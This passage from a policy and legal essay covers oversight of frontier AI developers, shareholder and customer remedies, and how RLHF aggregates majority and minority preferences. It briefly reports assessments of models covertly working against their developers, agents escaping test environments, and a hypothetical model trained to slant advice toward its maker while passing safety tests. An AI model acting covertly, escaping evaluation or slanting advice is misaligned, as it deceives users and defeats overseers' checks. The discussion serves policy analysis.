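Waiting for complete safety reviews could also hold up development indefinitely. If a developer had a new model ready every four months, but its one independent review team needed six months for each, the third review would finish ten months after that model was ready. By then the developer would have two newer ones. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long they take to build each model and how long outsiders take to check it. They accept that a review may sometimes take longer than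 training, but they want each developer to say in advance which questions it must answer before starting the next model, so that unanswered ones don't pile up.

Mehta instead proposes tightening controls gradually, much as bank regulators require more capital for riskier loans. He scores a model by multiplying its effective training compute $C$ by its autonomy $A$ and its reach $R$, where $A$ and $R$ range from 0 to 1. If a developer connected a model to more of its internal systems and raised $R$ from 0.1 to 0.5, the score would rise fivefold. The developer would then have to test the model more, deploy it more slowly or isolate it more strictly. This avoids many disputes about whether to stop entirely, but the developer still has to report $A$ and $R$ honestly, and someone must have the authority to act if it doesn't.

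The last objection is that outsiders may leak trade secrets or become targets for spies. CNA reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication for this reason. The risk is real, but six METR employees using Anthropic's own computers add little to the number of people who already have access. Keeping the model's architecture secret from them reduces the risk further but somewhat weakens the assessment, because what a company considers a trade secret may also help show how dangerous its model is.

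### Dangerous to whom?

Nearly all these checks test for whether a model is dangerous, and few cover whether its developer trained it to serve the developer at everyone else's expense. A model trained this way can pass every safety test.

The texts mostly support this. The Accord lists cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and unintended hacking. It also mentions alignment, but doesn't specify whose intentions a model should be aligned with. Apollo assessed whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. If OpenAI wanted a model to slant its advice in the company's favour, a model that did so would still do well on that assessment.

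SB 53 has the same gap. The catastrophic risks it covers include a model evading the control of its developer or user. If a chief executive secretly trained a model to serve him personally, the model might count as evading the company's control, but only if it could also cause deaths or damage on the scale the law requires. If the company deliberately trained a model to favour the company, the model would not be evading its control. The law also excludes risks from the lawful activity of the federal government, so it offers little protection against a president who uses AI to exploit legal powers.

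European law goes somewhat further. The code of practice that helps developers comply with the AI Act lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks they should assess. That could cover a model trained to push its owner's politics on a large population. The Act also classes AI systems intended to influence elections as high-risk, though the duties for those systems don't apply yet. Neither rule would clearly apply to a chatbot that gives slightly more optimistic forecasts for its maker than for its maker's rivals, even if millions of investors used it.

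METR's staff already at Anthropic can report on the company's practices but have no veto. They could test whether Claude favours Anthropic over its competitors, then look in the training records for the cause of any bias. Regulators could require similar tests before the dispute over powers to stop training or deployment is settled. SB 53 already requires developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, and an amendment could require them to publish how they test for bias in their own favour. Developers that didn't test as they had said they would could then face the existing penalty for breaking a published framework.

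## What investors, customers and the public can enforce

People who discover that a developer has harmed them by training or releasing a model can also sue. Their chances of winning depend on what the developer legally owes them, and most of the applicable law predates frontier AI.

### Self-dealing by a controller

Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware companies. Under Delaware law, directors and controlling shareholders owe their company a duty of loyalty, so they may not enrich themselves at its expense. Otherwise, under the business judgment rule, judges presume that directors acted honestly and with adequate information, and don't ask whether a decision was wise.

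The presumption doesn't hold when a controller is on both sides of a deal. Redburn, Ginsburg and Friedmann (2026) explain in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Heightened Protection for Controlling Stockholder Transactions* that Delaware courts traditionally examined such deals for "entire fairness". The controller had to prove that both the price and the way the parties reached it were fair.

Suppose the founders who control an AI developer also own a drug company. The developer sells the drug company six months' exclusive use of a new model for $10 million, although other drug companies would have paid $200 million. The developer's other investors could challenge this deal in court, where the founders would have to justify the price.

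Controllers could avoid the fairness test by letting a committee of independent directors negotiate the deal and making it conditional on a vote of the minority shareholders. If they took only one of these steps, the test still applied, but the burden of proof moved to the investors. In the Match Group case of 2024, the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that a controller needed both steps to avoid the test in any deal that gave it a special benefit. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) describes the concern this ruling caused among companies.

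In March 2025 the state legislature responded by passing SB 21. Deals with a controller now need only one of the two steps, unless they take the company private, which requires both. Sidley's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Section 144 Safe Harbor Amendments* notes that SB 21 also set standards for directors' independence and limited which internal records shareholders may inspect. The limit on records could matter most in an AI company, where an investor may have no other way to learn what a controller got from a model.

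SB 21 also defines "controller" to cover anyone with a majority of the votes, anyone who can elect a majority of the board, and some people with at least a third of the votes and power over management. Anthropic's founders probably qualify through their special share. The Long-Term Benefit Trust may qualify too, because it elects four of the seven directors.

An investor in the energy company Clearway challenged Delaware's SB 21 after Clearway bought $117 million of assets from its controlling shareholder, according to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*. On 27 February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld the statute, including its application to most past deals. A controller who meets the statute's conditions is now safe from damages and court orders, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

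In the drug company example, the founders could now ask a committee of the developer's directors to approve the deal. If the committee members had no stake in the deal, knew the facts and were free to refuse, other investors who challenged it in court would probably lose. *DExit Averted* (2026), by Faruqi & Faruqi, a law firm that represents investors, suggests that investors bargain for protection before a deal closes or campaign to replace directors. A campaign would be little use at a company whose founders hold most of the votes.

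Shareholders rarely win lawsuits over ordinary training decisions. If the founders devote more computing power to coding than to medicine, every shareholder gains or loses in proportion, so the business judgment rule applies. A founder who had the model trained to recommend a business he owned privately would be self-dealing, but investors might have to find the evidence in raters' instructions or a reward formula. If the model were trained to favour the company's own products, investors would have little reason to complain, because they would share the profits. Users whom the company exploits get no help from the duty of loyalty, because it protects the company from its controller.

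Directors can also be liable for ignoring safety altogether. In 2021 a Delaware judge let shareholders sue Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX crashes because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring aircraft safety. The case settled for $237.5 million. An AI developer's board that never asked whether agents were escaping their test environment might face a similar claim. But investors must show that directors acted in bad faith, which is very hard if the board has a safety committee that meets regularly.

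A Meta shareholder sued, arguing that because most investors own shares in many companies, Meta's directors should consider the damage its products do to the wider economy. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2024, holding that directors must promote the value of their own company.

### Suits over a public benefit

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so their directors have to balance investors' interests against those of outsiders, including users harmed by a slanted model.

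That user can't enforce the duty, because under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors don't owe it to the people affected. Only shareholders who hold at least 2% of the company's shares, alone or together, can sue to enforce it. If the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%.

At Anthropic's offer value of $1.1 trillion, 2% would be $22 billion. The alternative threshold for listed companies is $2 million, or about 24,100 shares at the offer price of $83. A hundred people with $20,000 of shares each could bring a case together. OpenAI was still unlisted at the start of December 2026, so its investors needed the full 2%. A stock market listing therefore gives many more people the right to sue, even if it gives them no influence over the company's decisions.

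Winning a suit is much harder than qualifying to bring one. Directors who are informed and have no conflict of interest satisfy the duty to balance interests unless their decision is one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Training a model mainly for profitable customers would easily meet this standard, but releasing a model after the company's own tests had shown that it would help people make biological weapons might not. Even if directors without a conflict fail to meet the duty, the statute says they have not necessarily acted disloyally or in bad faith, so the company's charter can protect them from paying damages. The realistic aim of a suit would be a court order to reconsider or stop a decision.

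Open Casebook points out that Delaware sets no minimum shareholding for derivative suits at ordinary companies. In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, and any money recovered goes to the company. An Anthropic investor with one share could therefore sue this way over self-dealing, but would need $2 million of shares to sue over the board's neglect of the public.

A public benefit corporation must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The company does not have to publish this report unless its own rules require it. If Anthropic or OpenAI published the report and included tests of whether its models favoured the company, outsiders would have better evidence and shareholders could see whether the board had acted on the results.

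### The Texas threshold

SpaceX, which owns xAI, moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024. A 2025 Texas statute, SB 29, lets listed companies set a minimum shareholding of up to 3% for bringing a derivative suit, according to The Texas Lawbook. SpaceX's prospectus, the *S-1/A*, confirms that the company adopted the full 3% and states that such a stake is worth about $53 billion. That matches 3% of the company's $1.77 trillion valuation, based on an offer price of $135 and about 13.1 billion shares.

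| Type of suit | Minimum holding | Value at the offer price |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative suit at an ordinary Delaware company | Any shares | The price of one share |
| Public benefit suit at Anthropic before it listed | 2% | $22 billion |
| Public benefit suit at Anthropic now | The lesser of 2% and $2 million | $2 million |
| Derivative suit at SpaceX | 3% | About $53 billion |

Shareholders may combine their holdings in Texas too, but even large pension funds together rarely own 3% of such a company. Deminor's *How SpaceX’s IPO Locks the Courthouse Door on Shareholders* quotes pension officials who thought that probably "only Mr. Musk himself" could meet the requirement. Deminor makes its money from investors' lawsuits, but the size of the funds' holdings supports the officials' view.

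If Musk had xAI's models give special help to Tesla, which he also runs, SpaceX's smaller investors would have the kind of complaint that the entire fairness standard was designed for. In practice, almost none of them could sue on the company's behalf. An investor with a 3% stake would still have to prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing breach of the law or an act beyond the company's powers.

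SpaceX has also barred shareholders from suing as a group and made them give up jury trials. Most disputes must go to the Texas Business Court, and some that it can't hear go to arbitration. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer to Implement the SEC's New* (2026) suggests that the ban on group suits may matter more than the arbitration rule. That seems right, since an investor who has lost $2,000 can't sensibly pay for a case alone. SpaceX concedes in the prospectus that a case could cost more than a shareholder stands to recover.

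A federal court has upheld a similar ownership threshold at another Texas company, but SpaceX warns investors that courts may reject some of its rules. One doubtful rule would send claims under a federal securities law to Texas's business court, although Congress reserved those claims for federal courts.

### What a customer's contract says

A business customer's rights come mostly from its contract, and the developer writes the standard version. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms let the company end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. Its policy on old models promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring one. OpenAI gave longer notice for GPT-5, at six months. Google Cloud's general terms in 2025 promised 12 months' notice before discontinuing a service, unless Google replaced it with something materially similar. A newer model might count as such a replacement, even for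 a customer who had spent months testing the old one.

A supplier may also be able to cut a customer's capacity without ending the contract. In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew most of its direct supply of Claude to Windsurf, a programming tool that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Windsurf's chief executive said he had received less than five days' notice. OpenAI gave Cursor eleven weeks' notice in 2026. If a firm needs 16 weeks to rebuild its product and loses $100,000 for each week without the product, it would lose $500,000 with eleven weeks' notice and more than $1.5 million with five days' notice.

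The firm probably couldn't recover that money. The supplier didn't breach the contract if it gave the agreed notice, and even if it didn't give notice, the contract usually limits what it must pay. Anthropic's 2025 terms excluded lost profits and capped its liability at the fees the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. For a customer spending $650 a month, that cap would be $7,800.

A customer moving to another supplier can export its documents, prompts and training examples, but not the weights of a model it has fine-tuned on a developer's closed system. OpenAI's 2025 business terms provided for deleting a customer's content within 30 days after the contract ended, so a customer could lose anything it hadn't already exported.

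The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets customers of cloud services leave with no more than two months' notice. The provider must help them move and let them retrieve their data, and from January 2027 it may not charge them for switching. The law probably covers many AI services that run in the cloud, but it doesn't require a developer to hand over its model or keep an old one running.

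A large customer can negotiate better contract terms. It could ask for access to a named model version for two years, notice at least as long as its own testing takes, and a refund if the developer withdraws the model early. A hospital may value the fixed version more than the refund because it has to test every change. The developer would reasonably want an exception for emergencies, such as a newly discovered flaw that helps attackers. The contract could let the developer suspend the service immediately in an emergency but require it to explain why and to restore the service or pay compensation within a set time. Small customers rarely get such terms, though they can benefit if they buy through a cloud company that has negotiated them.

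### When refusing to supply is illegal

A customer without a useful contract might turn to competition law, which sometimes requires a dominant company to deal with others. In the United States, however, the Supreme Court held in Verizon v. Trinko (2004) that even a monopolist can generally choose its customers. The main exception comes from Aspen Skiing (1985), in which the owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains ended a profitable joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. A developer might fall within that exception if it ended profitable sales purely to destroy a rival, but probably not if it pointed to a breach of its terms or copying of its model.

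European law is somewhat more favourable to customers. In Bronner (1998), a small newspaper wanted to use a larger rival's home delivery network, and the EU's highest court held that the rival could refuse unless the service was indispensable, meaning that no realistic substitute existed or could be built. A customer denied access to a frontier model would struggle to meet this test, since it could turn to two or three rival developers or an open-weight model a few months behind. The customer would also first have to show that the developer was dominant, which is difficult when three companies share most of the market.

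The court relaxed the test in February 2025, in a case about Google's refusal to make an Italian app for charging electric cars work with Android Auto. It ruled that the app's owner did not have to prove that access was indispensable, because Google had built the system for other companies' apps and not only for its own business. AI developers also open their programming interfaces to other companies, so a customer in Europe who was refused access could try the same argument. The developer could still defend the refusal by showing that access would threaten security. That defence would be strong for a model like Mythos, but much weaker for a chatbot that the developer already sells to everyone else.

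Delay is another obstacle, because a competition case usually takes years. Suppose only one developer has a model that can find certain security flaws, and rivals will match it in six months. The model may be indispensable to a water company during those six months, but by the time a court ruled, substitutes would exist and attackers would already have had them too.

Competition authorities can act faster by issuing temporary orders. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that kept rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp, and the European Commission opened its own investigation the same month. In the United States, xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that building ChatGPT into the iPhone's software shut out other chatbots. These disputes are about AI companies' access to users, and none of them would make a developer supply its model to a customer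 it had turned away.

Customers would have a stronger legal case if several developers agreed to refuse to serve them, because competition law treats an agreement between rivals much more severely than one company's decision. They also would not have to show that any single model was indispensable. An antitrust exemption for safety cooperation could remove that protection unless it excluded agreements about whom to serve.

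### People with no contract and no shares

Tort law is the most developed protection for outsiders, because a developer can owe people a duty of care without a contract. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs, some of whom are relatives of users who died, say ChatGPT was unreasonably dangerous because it reinforced delusions and encouraged suicidal thoughts. The plaintiffs must prove that the product was defective and that it caused the harm, which is difficult when the user was already ill.

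Other claims come from people harmed by someone else's use of a model. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reports that the estate of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman killed by her son has sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT fed his delusions. Michigan Public (2026) describes a class action by teenagers who say a man used AI tools to make sexual images of them. The defendants are SpaceX's AI business and Stability AI, which publishes open-weight image models. The teenagers' lawyers at Lieff Cabraser allege that Stability AI removed safety restrictions because a more restricted version had been less popular. If the court accepts this argument, a developer could be liable for how it built and trained a model it can no longer recall.

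The EU is making such claims easier. Its new product liability rules cover software, including AI, that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. Injured people don't have to prove the developer was careless. If they show a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume the product was defective if the developer refuses. But the rules cover only physical and psychological injury, damaged property and lost data, so someone who merely got worse advice can't use them.

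Discrimination law can apply to software companies that never deal with the people they affect. In Mobley v. Workday, a job applicant claims that Workday's screening software rejected him because of his race, age and disability. Workday argued that it was not the employer, but in 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In 2025 she allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim.

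The same theory might apply to a frontier developer whose model screened applicants, though the supplier of a general-purpose model is less involved in the decision than Workday was. Discrimination law also protects only certain characteristics, so it would not usually prohibit a model from marking people down for criticising its developer.

Consumer law is broader, and state attorneys general can enforce it without having suffered a loss themselves. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety. In September the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. That request was still pending in mid-November. In October eight more states sued OpenAI, asking for penalties and a ban on self-improving models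 unless the company can ensure they are aligned with human values.

### The suit to stop frontier development

The broadest case began on 12 November, when four nonprofit groups filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They want a court order to stop the companies from developing or deploying new frontier models. According to Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks*, the order would also stop work on systems that improve themselves without human oversight.

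The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which the state's attorney general used against OpenAI four days later. It lets a plaintiff ask a judge to stop a business practice that breaks some other law, and the groups say the companies are creating a public nuisance. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents from the previous months, including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

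To sue under this law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with harms from the companies' models. That argument has some support from a 2023 California Supreme Court decision, which let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna because the association's staff had spent time responding to one of Aetna's policies. The groups must show that the models forced them to spend money they would not otherwise have spent, and that they did not spend it just to prepare the lawsuit.

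They may find it harder to get the order they want. The companies' leaders have said publicly that AI could be catastrophic, which helps to show that they knew of the danger but not that the next model will cause unlawful harm. A judge may also think that Congress should decide whether to halt an industry. A narrower order is more likely, such as one requiring secure test environments. Suing all five companies has one advantage over the states' cases against OpenAI, because an order would not stop one developer while its American rivals continued.

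### Harms that nobody can sue over

Many of the losses described earlier fall outside these laws. A small university that a chatbot leaves out of its recommendations doesn't know which students would have applied. An investor who gets a slightly optimistic forecast from a chatbot about its maker can't show that a neutral one would have changed their decision. Voters who drift towards a model's political position have lost nothing that a court can measure. If a developer gives early access to a model to one region's water company but not to a rival region's, the second company's customers have no claim either.

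If biased recommendations cost ten million users $5 each, the total loss is $50 million, but no single user would sue for $5. A class action could combine their claims, but developers' terms may forbid it. OpenAI's 2025 consumer terms, for instance, required individual arbitration for most disputes with American users. Those terms don't bind an attorney general, so public officials are usually the only realistic plaintiffs for such losses.

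After a seizure of power, people would have an obvious legal claim, but there might be no independent court to hear it. They would need to sue beforehand, when they could show only a risk.

### When a protection becomes a weapon

Stronger rights for minorities would fill some of these gaps, but they also have a drawback. Suppose a developer wants to disable a feature that criminals have begun to exploit. Disabling it would prevent $100 million of harm to outsiders but cost 20 business customers $1 million each. The developer is willing to spend up to $30 million of its own money to protect the outsiders.

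If the developer has to compensate the customers, it pays $20 million and disables the feature. If each customer can veto the change, each can ask for more than it would lose. If they all ask for $2 million, the developer would have to pay $40 million and would drop the plan. Economists call this the hold-out problem. The safety measure can fail even if no customer opposes it, because each may try for a better price.

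In 1972, legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed described two ways the law can protect an owner. It can forbid anyone to take something without the owner's consent, or it can let them take it and make them pay a price set by a court. Requiring consent protects better against theft, while requiring payment works better when many people would otherwise have to agree. Four common protections for minorities differ in much the same way.

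| Protection | Who can block a decision | Scope for demanding payment | Effect on a safety measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | Nobody until it takes effect, then ordinary shareholders | Little | May give later decisions to less cautious investors |
| Class vote | Holders of enough shares in the class | Large if it covers ordinary decisions | Can stop it |
| Compensation | Nobody | Small, because a court sets the amount | Allows it at a price |
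| Exit right | Nobody directly | Some, if many threaten to leave together | Can make it unaffordable |

A sunset clause ends a controller's extra votes after a fixed period. Whitehead reports in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future* that public pension funds are lobbying for such limits. SpaceX has no sunset clause, according to the National Law Review (2026). A sunset clause creates no hold-out problem, because it doesn't give any small group a veto. But it transfers power to investors, who may be more eager than a founder to release a profitable but dangerous model. A sunset clause that ended Anthropic's trust would help its shareholders more than the public.

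A class vote lets one group of shareholders approve or reject a decision separately. It is useful against a controller who wants to reduce that group's rights or sell the company something at an inflated price. SpaceX's charter removes several class votes that Texas law would otherwise provide, including some on changes to the shares. But if a class vote covered training or release decisions, investors could block a costly delay or ask for payment to accept it.

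This makes SB 21 look more reasonable. When a controller needed a minority vote to escape the fairness test, a fund could buy enough shares to threaten the vote and demand better terms. Now the controller can use an independent committee instead, which removes most of the fund's bargaining power, but minority investors must depend on directors whom the controller may have helped to choose. A law could keep the minority vote for the largest deals, where the temptation to cheat is greatest, and accept that some funds will hold out for better terms.

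Compensation lets a decision go ahead but makes the controller consider the harm to others. It works well for a customer who must rebuild a product, because an accountant can estimate the expense. It works badly for political influence or lost privacy, and it fails if the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Compensation for investors can also discourage caution. If shareholders could claim their lost profits whenever a developer delayed a model, a delay that cost the company $10 billion in profits would also expose it to $10 billion in claims.

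An exit right lets minority investors leave on fair terms. Delaware shareholders who object to a merger can sometimes ask a court to set the value of their shares, which is called appraisal. Holders of listed shares generally lose this right when they receive only listed shares in exchange, because they can sell on the stock exchange. Richards, Layton & Finger (2018) call this exception the "market out". But the controller's decision may already have lowered the market price, so selling doesn't always compensate them fully. A broader exit right would be dangerous if it let investors demand their money back whenever a company paused a model. Anthropic might then have to find $110 billion for the holders of a tenth of the company, so it would probably not pause.

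Lawsuits can have the same effect as a veto. A hedge fund that wants faster releases could meet the $2 million threshold for public benefit suits and sue Anthropic for being too careful, because the directors' duty to balance interests includes investors' profits. The lenient test for directors' decisions would probably defeat the suit, which is a good reason not to tighten that test for every decision. A stricter test could apply only when directors had neglected people outside the company, so directors would still be free to be more cautious than their investors would like.

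## Training objectives that count minority preferences

Lawsuits mostly come after a model is in use. A developer could protect minorities earlier by training the model towards an objective that counts their preferences. The usual objective counts them poorly, even when the developer means no harm.

### How pooling hides disagreement

Most chatbots go through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Engineers then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score $r$, so that the gap between two scores predicts how often raters choose one over the other:

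$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Equal scores predict an even split, and a gap of about 2.2 predicts that A wins nine times in ten.

Suppose 70% of raters choose A over B nine times in ten, while the other 30% choose B nine times in ten. Separate reward models for the two groups would have reward gaps of 2.2 in opposite directions. But developers usually pool the choices and train one reward model without identifying the raters. A wins $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$ of the pooled comparisons, so the fitted gap is $\ln(0.66/0.34)$, also about 0.66. The pooled data would look the same if every rater chose A 66% of the time.

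Training then turns this modest lead into a near-total victory. The developer rewards the model for high-scoring answers and penalises it for drifting from its starting behaviour $\pi_0$. If the penalty has weight $\beta$, the best policy gives answer $y$ with probability

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

If the model starts by giving A and B equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds of A become about 760 to 1, so the model gives A about 99.9% of the time. If $\beta$ were 1, it would give A only 66% of the time. The choice of $\beta$, a technical setting few outsiders have heard of, therefore determines how much the model reflects the minority's preference.

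Giving most people what they want may seem fair if the choice matters equally to everyone, but *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a case where it matters more to a minority. Most users of a college application chatbot are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so training removes information that poorer students need. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing this information and 20% gain 10, showing it adds an average of 1.2 units per user, even though four out of five raters would vote against it.

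Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that if raters compare randomly chosen pairs of answers, a reward model trained on their pooled choices ranks answers by Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by how often it beats the others on average.

Under this rule, the winner can depend on which losing answers are on the list. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B and B to C, while 40% prefer B to C and C to A. If they compare only A and B, A wins with 60%. If the developer adds C, A still wins 60% of its comparisons, but B wins 70% (40% against A and all of them against C). B now gets the higher reward, although nobody prefers C to B. A developer who chooses which answers raters see can therefore change the result without changing any votes.

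### Other ways to combine preferences

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much people can lose when a developer learns only from comparisons. They score each person's benefit from an answer between 0 and 1. Distortion is the best achievable average benefit divided by the average that the trained model provides, so a distortion of 2 means people get half of what they could have had. If each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

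$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{s}+1}{e^{s}-1},$$

where $s$ is how sharply people's choices follow their benefits. At $s = 5$, a rater picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99.3% of the time, and the limit is about 2.5. For large $s$, standard training can do at least twice as badly as the limit. It can do far worse once the penalty ties the model to its starting behaviour. These are worst cases, and the usual loss may be much smaller.

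A method called Nash learning reaches this limit. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a head-to-head vote:

$$\pi = \arg\max_{\pi_1} \min_{\pi_2} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_1,\, y \sim \pi_2}[M_{xy}],$$

where $M_{xy}$ is the share of people who prefer $x$ to $y$ minus the share who prefer $y$ to $x$. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by two to one, the model gives each answer a third of the time. But when there are only two answers, the more popular one beats every mixture. In the 70/30 example Nash learning always gives A, so it improves the guaranteed average without protecting the minority.

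A proportional rule would protect a minority's preference. If group $u$ makes up a share $\eta_u$ of the population and would choose the mixture of answers $\pi_u$ for itself, the model uses $\pi = \sum_u \eta_u \pi_u$. When 70% of people want answer A and 30% want B, the model gives A 70% of the time and B 30%. Two people who ask the same question may then get different advice by chance, which is harmless for film recommendations but not for medical doses. Proportionality is also wrong for questions of fact, because a false answer that 30% of raters liked would go to 30% of users.

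Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, instead maximise the reward of whichever group is worst off:

$$\max_\pi \min_u \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_u(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The last term is the penalty for drifting from the starting behaviour. If the majority scores A at 1.1 and B at −1.1, and the minority scores them the other way round, the model gives each answer half the time, whatever the groups' sizes. A group of 1% would have as much influence as a group of 30%.

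*MPO* (2025), a paper on mixing preferences, relates this objective to a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, with the weights set to make the total as low as possible. Fixed weights would help the minority much less. If the weights were fixed at 0.6 and 0.4, the model in the example would still give A about 99% of the time.

Comparisons also can't determine which group is worst off, because they show only the gaps between scores. Adding 3 to both of the minority's scores changes none of its predicted choices, but it makes the minority look better off whatever the model does. The model would then favor the majority and give A almost every time. A developer could therefore claim to use MaxMin while canceling its effect by adding a single number to the minority's scores.

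The last option is to give different groups different answers. The table compares the rules in the 70/30 example.

| Rule | Majority gets its favourite | Minority gets its favourite | Average person gets their group's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward, $\beta = 0.1$ | 99.9% | 0.1% | 70% |
| Nash learning | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Proportional | 70% | 30% | 58% |
| MaxMin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
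| Separate answers | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

### What the experiments found

Chakraborty and colleagues trained a small open model on choices that GPT-4 made while simulating two groups of raters with opposing preferences. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, a pooled reward model predicted the majority's choices correctly 71.6% of the time and the minority's 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. The pooled version won only 45% of these comparisons by the minority's standards, so training had made the model worse for that group. The MaxMin version won 60%. It also did slightly better by the majority's standards, at 57.5% against 55.1%, but that difference could be chance because there were only 50 test questions.

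The method didn't require labels showing which group each rater belonged to. It fitted two reward models, assigned each rater to the one that better predicted their choices, then refitted both and repeated. It sorted every rater correctly within four rounds. Real people's opinions don't divide so neatly, and a minority may agree with the majority on most questions.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth tested separate answers more realistically in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (October 2026). They trained a single policy that varies its choices with the groups a user belongs to, even when those groups overlap. The data were ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people, grouped by traits such as age, gender, coffee expertise and having children. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, versus 1.28 under Nash learning. Roughly speaking, it got 93% of the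 benefit it would have had from its best single mixture, compared with 78% under Nash learning.

Choosing coffees at random gave a distortion of 1.12, so a large part of the improvement came from not favouring the most popular coffee. Random choice did much worse in a second test, where an AI model rated six explanations of why the sky is blue, two of them false. Its distortion there was 1.74, compared with 1.07 for the group-based policy and 1.36 for Nash learning.

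Brodkey and colleagues fixed the groups in advance and chose the coffee groups by judgment, after looking at part of the data. Learning about small groups also takes a lot of data. To learn as much about a group that makes up 1% of the population as about one that makes up 30%, the developer needs about 30 times as many raters in total.

The method also requires the developer to know which groups users belong to, and the developer could use that information to flatter each group or slant its advice differently for each. Giving groups separate answers doesn't help with decisions that apply to everyone, such as how a health ministry's model should rank patients' messages.

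### Raters who misreport

Raters who understand the rule can manipulate it. In the three-answer example, the 60% who like A best could pretend to prefer C to B. B's average would fall from 70% to 40%, C's would be 50%, and A would win with 60%.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that several existing methods, including MaxMin, reward raters for misreporting their preferences. In a method that maximises raters' average benefit, one dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about something that nobody, including that rater, cares about.

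Completely removing raters' incentive to misreport their preferences can sacrifice much of the achievable benefit. With $k$ raters, any method under which honesty is always the best policy can guarantee at most $1/k$ of that benefit, or a tenth with ten raters. The proof uses a classic result about voting, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed rater's preferences or choose between two fixed answers.

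Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise that fits a separate reward model to each rater and takes the median of the raters' weights on each feature of an answer. A few raters who exaggerate hardly move the median, so under some further assumptions raters gain little by lying. But when 70% of raters want one thing and 30% want the opposite, the median reflects the majority's preference, and the minority is still outvoted.

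### When joint owners disagree about the future

Several companies or governments might own an AI system together and have to agree on its objective. A sensible minimum is that its policy be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one owner without being worse for another. If the owners agree about how the world works, the system can achieve this by maximising a weighted sum of their interests with fixed weights, a result that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi.

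Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, proved that fixed weights are not enough when the owners have different beliefs. A Pareto-optimal system must judge each owner's interests by that owner's own beliefs. It must also multiply each owner's weight by the probability which that owner had given to what the system has since observed. After rescaling so that the weights add up to 1, owner $i$'s weight becomes

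$$w_i' = \frac{w_i P_i}{\sum_j w_j P_j}.$$

Suppose two governments share a system that allocates water and start with equal weights. One thinks a drought this year has a probability of 0.8, and the other thinks 0.2. Their weights become 0.8 and 0.2 if the drought comes, and 0.2 and 0.8 if it doesn't. If the drought comes and a second event to which they gave the same probabilities also happens, the weights become about 0.94 and 0.06.

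The owners have in effect made a bet, and each expects to win it. In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob share a cake. Each values half of it at 20 and all of it at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. If they agree that whoever is right gets the whole cake, each expects a value of $0.9 \times 30 = 27$, more than the 20 from splitting it equally.

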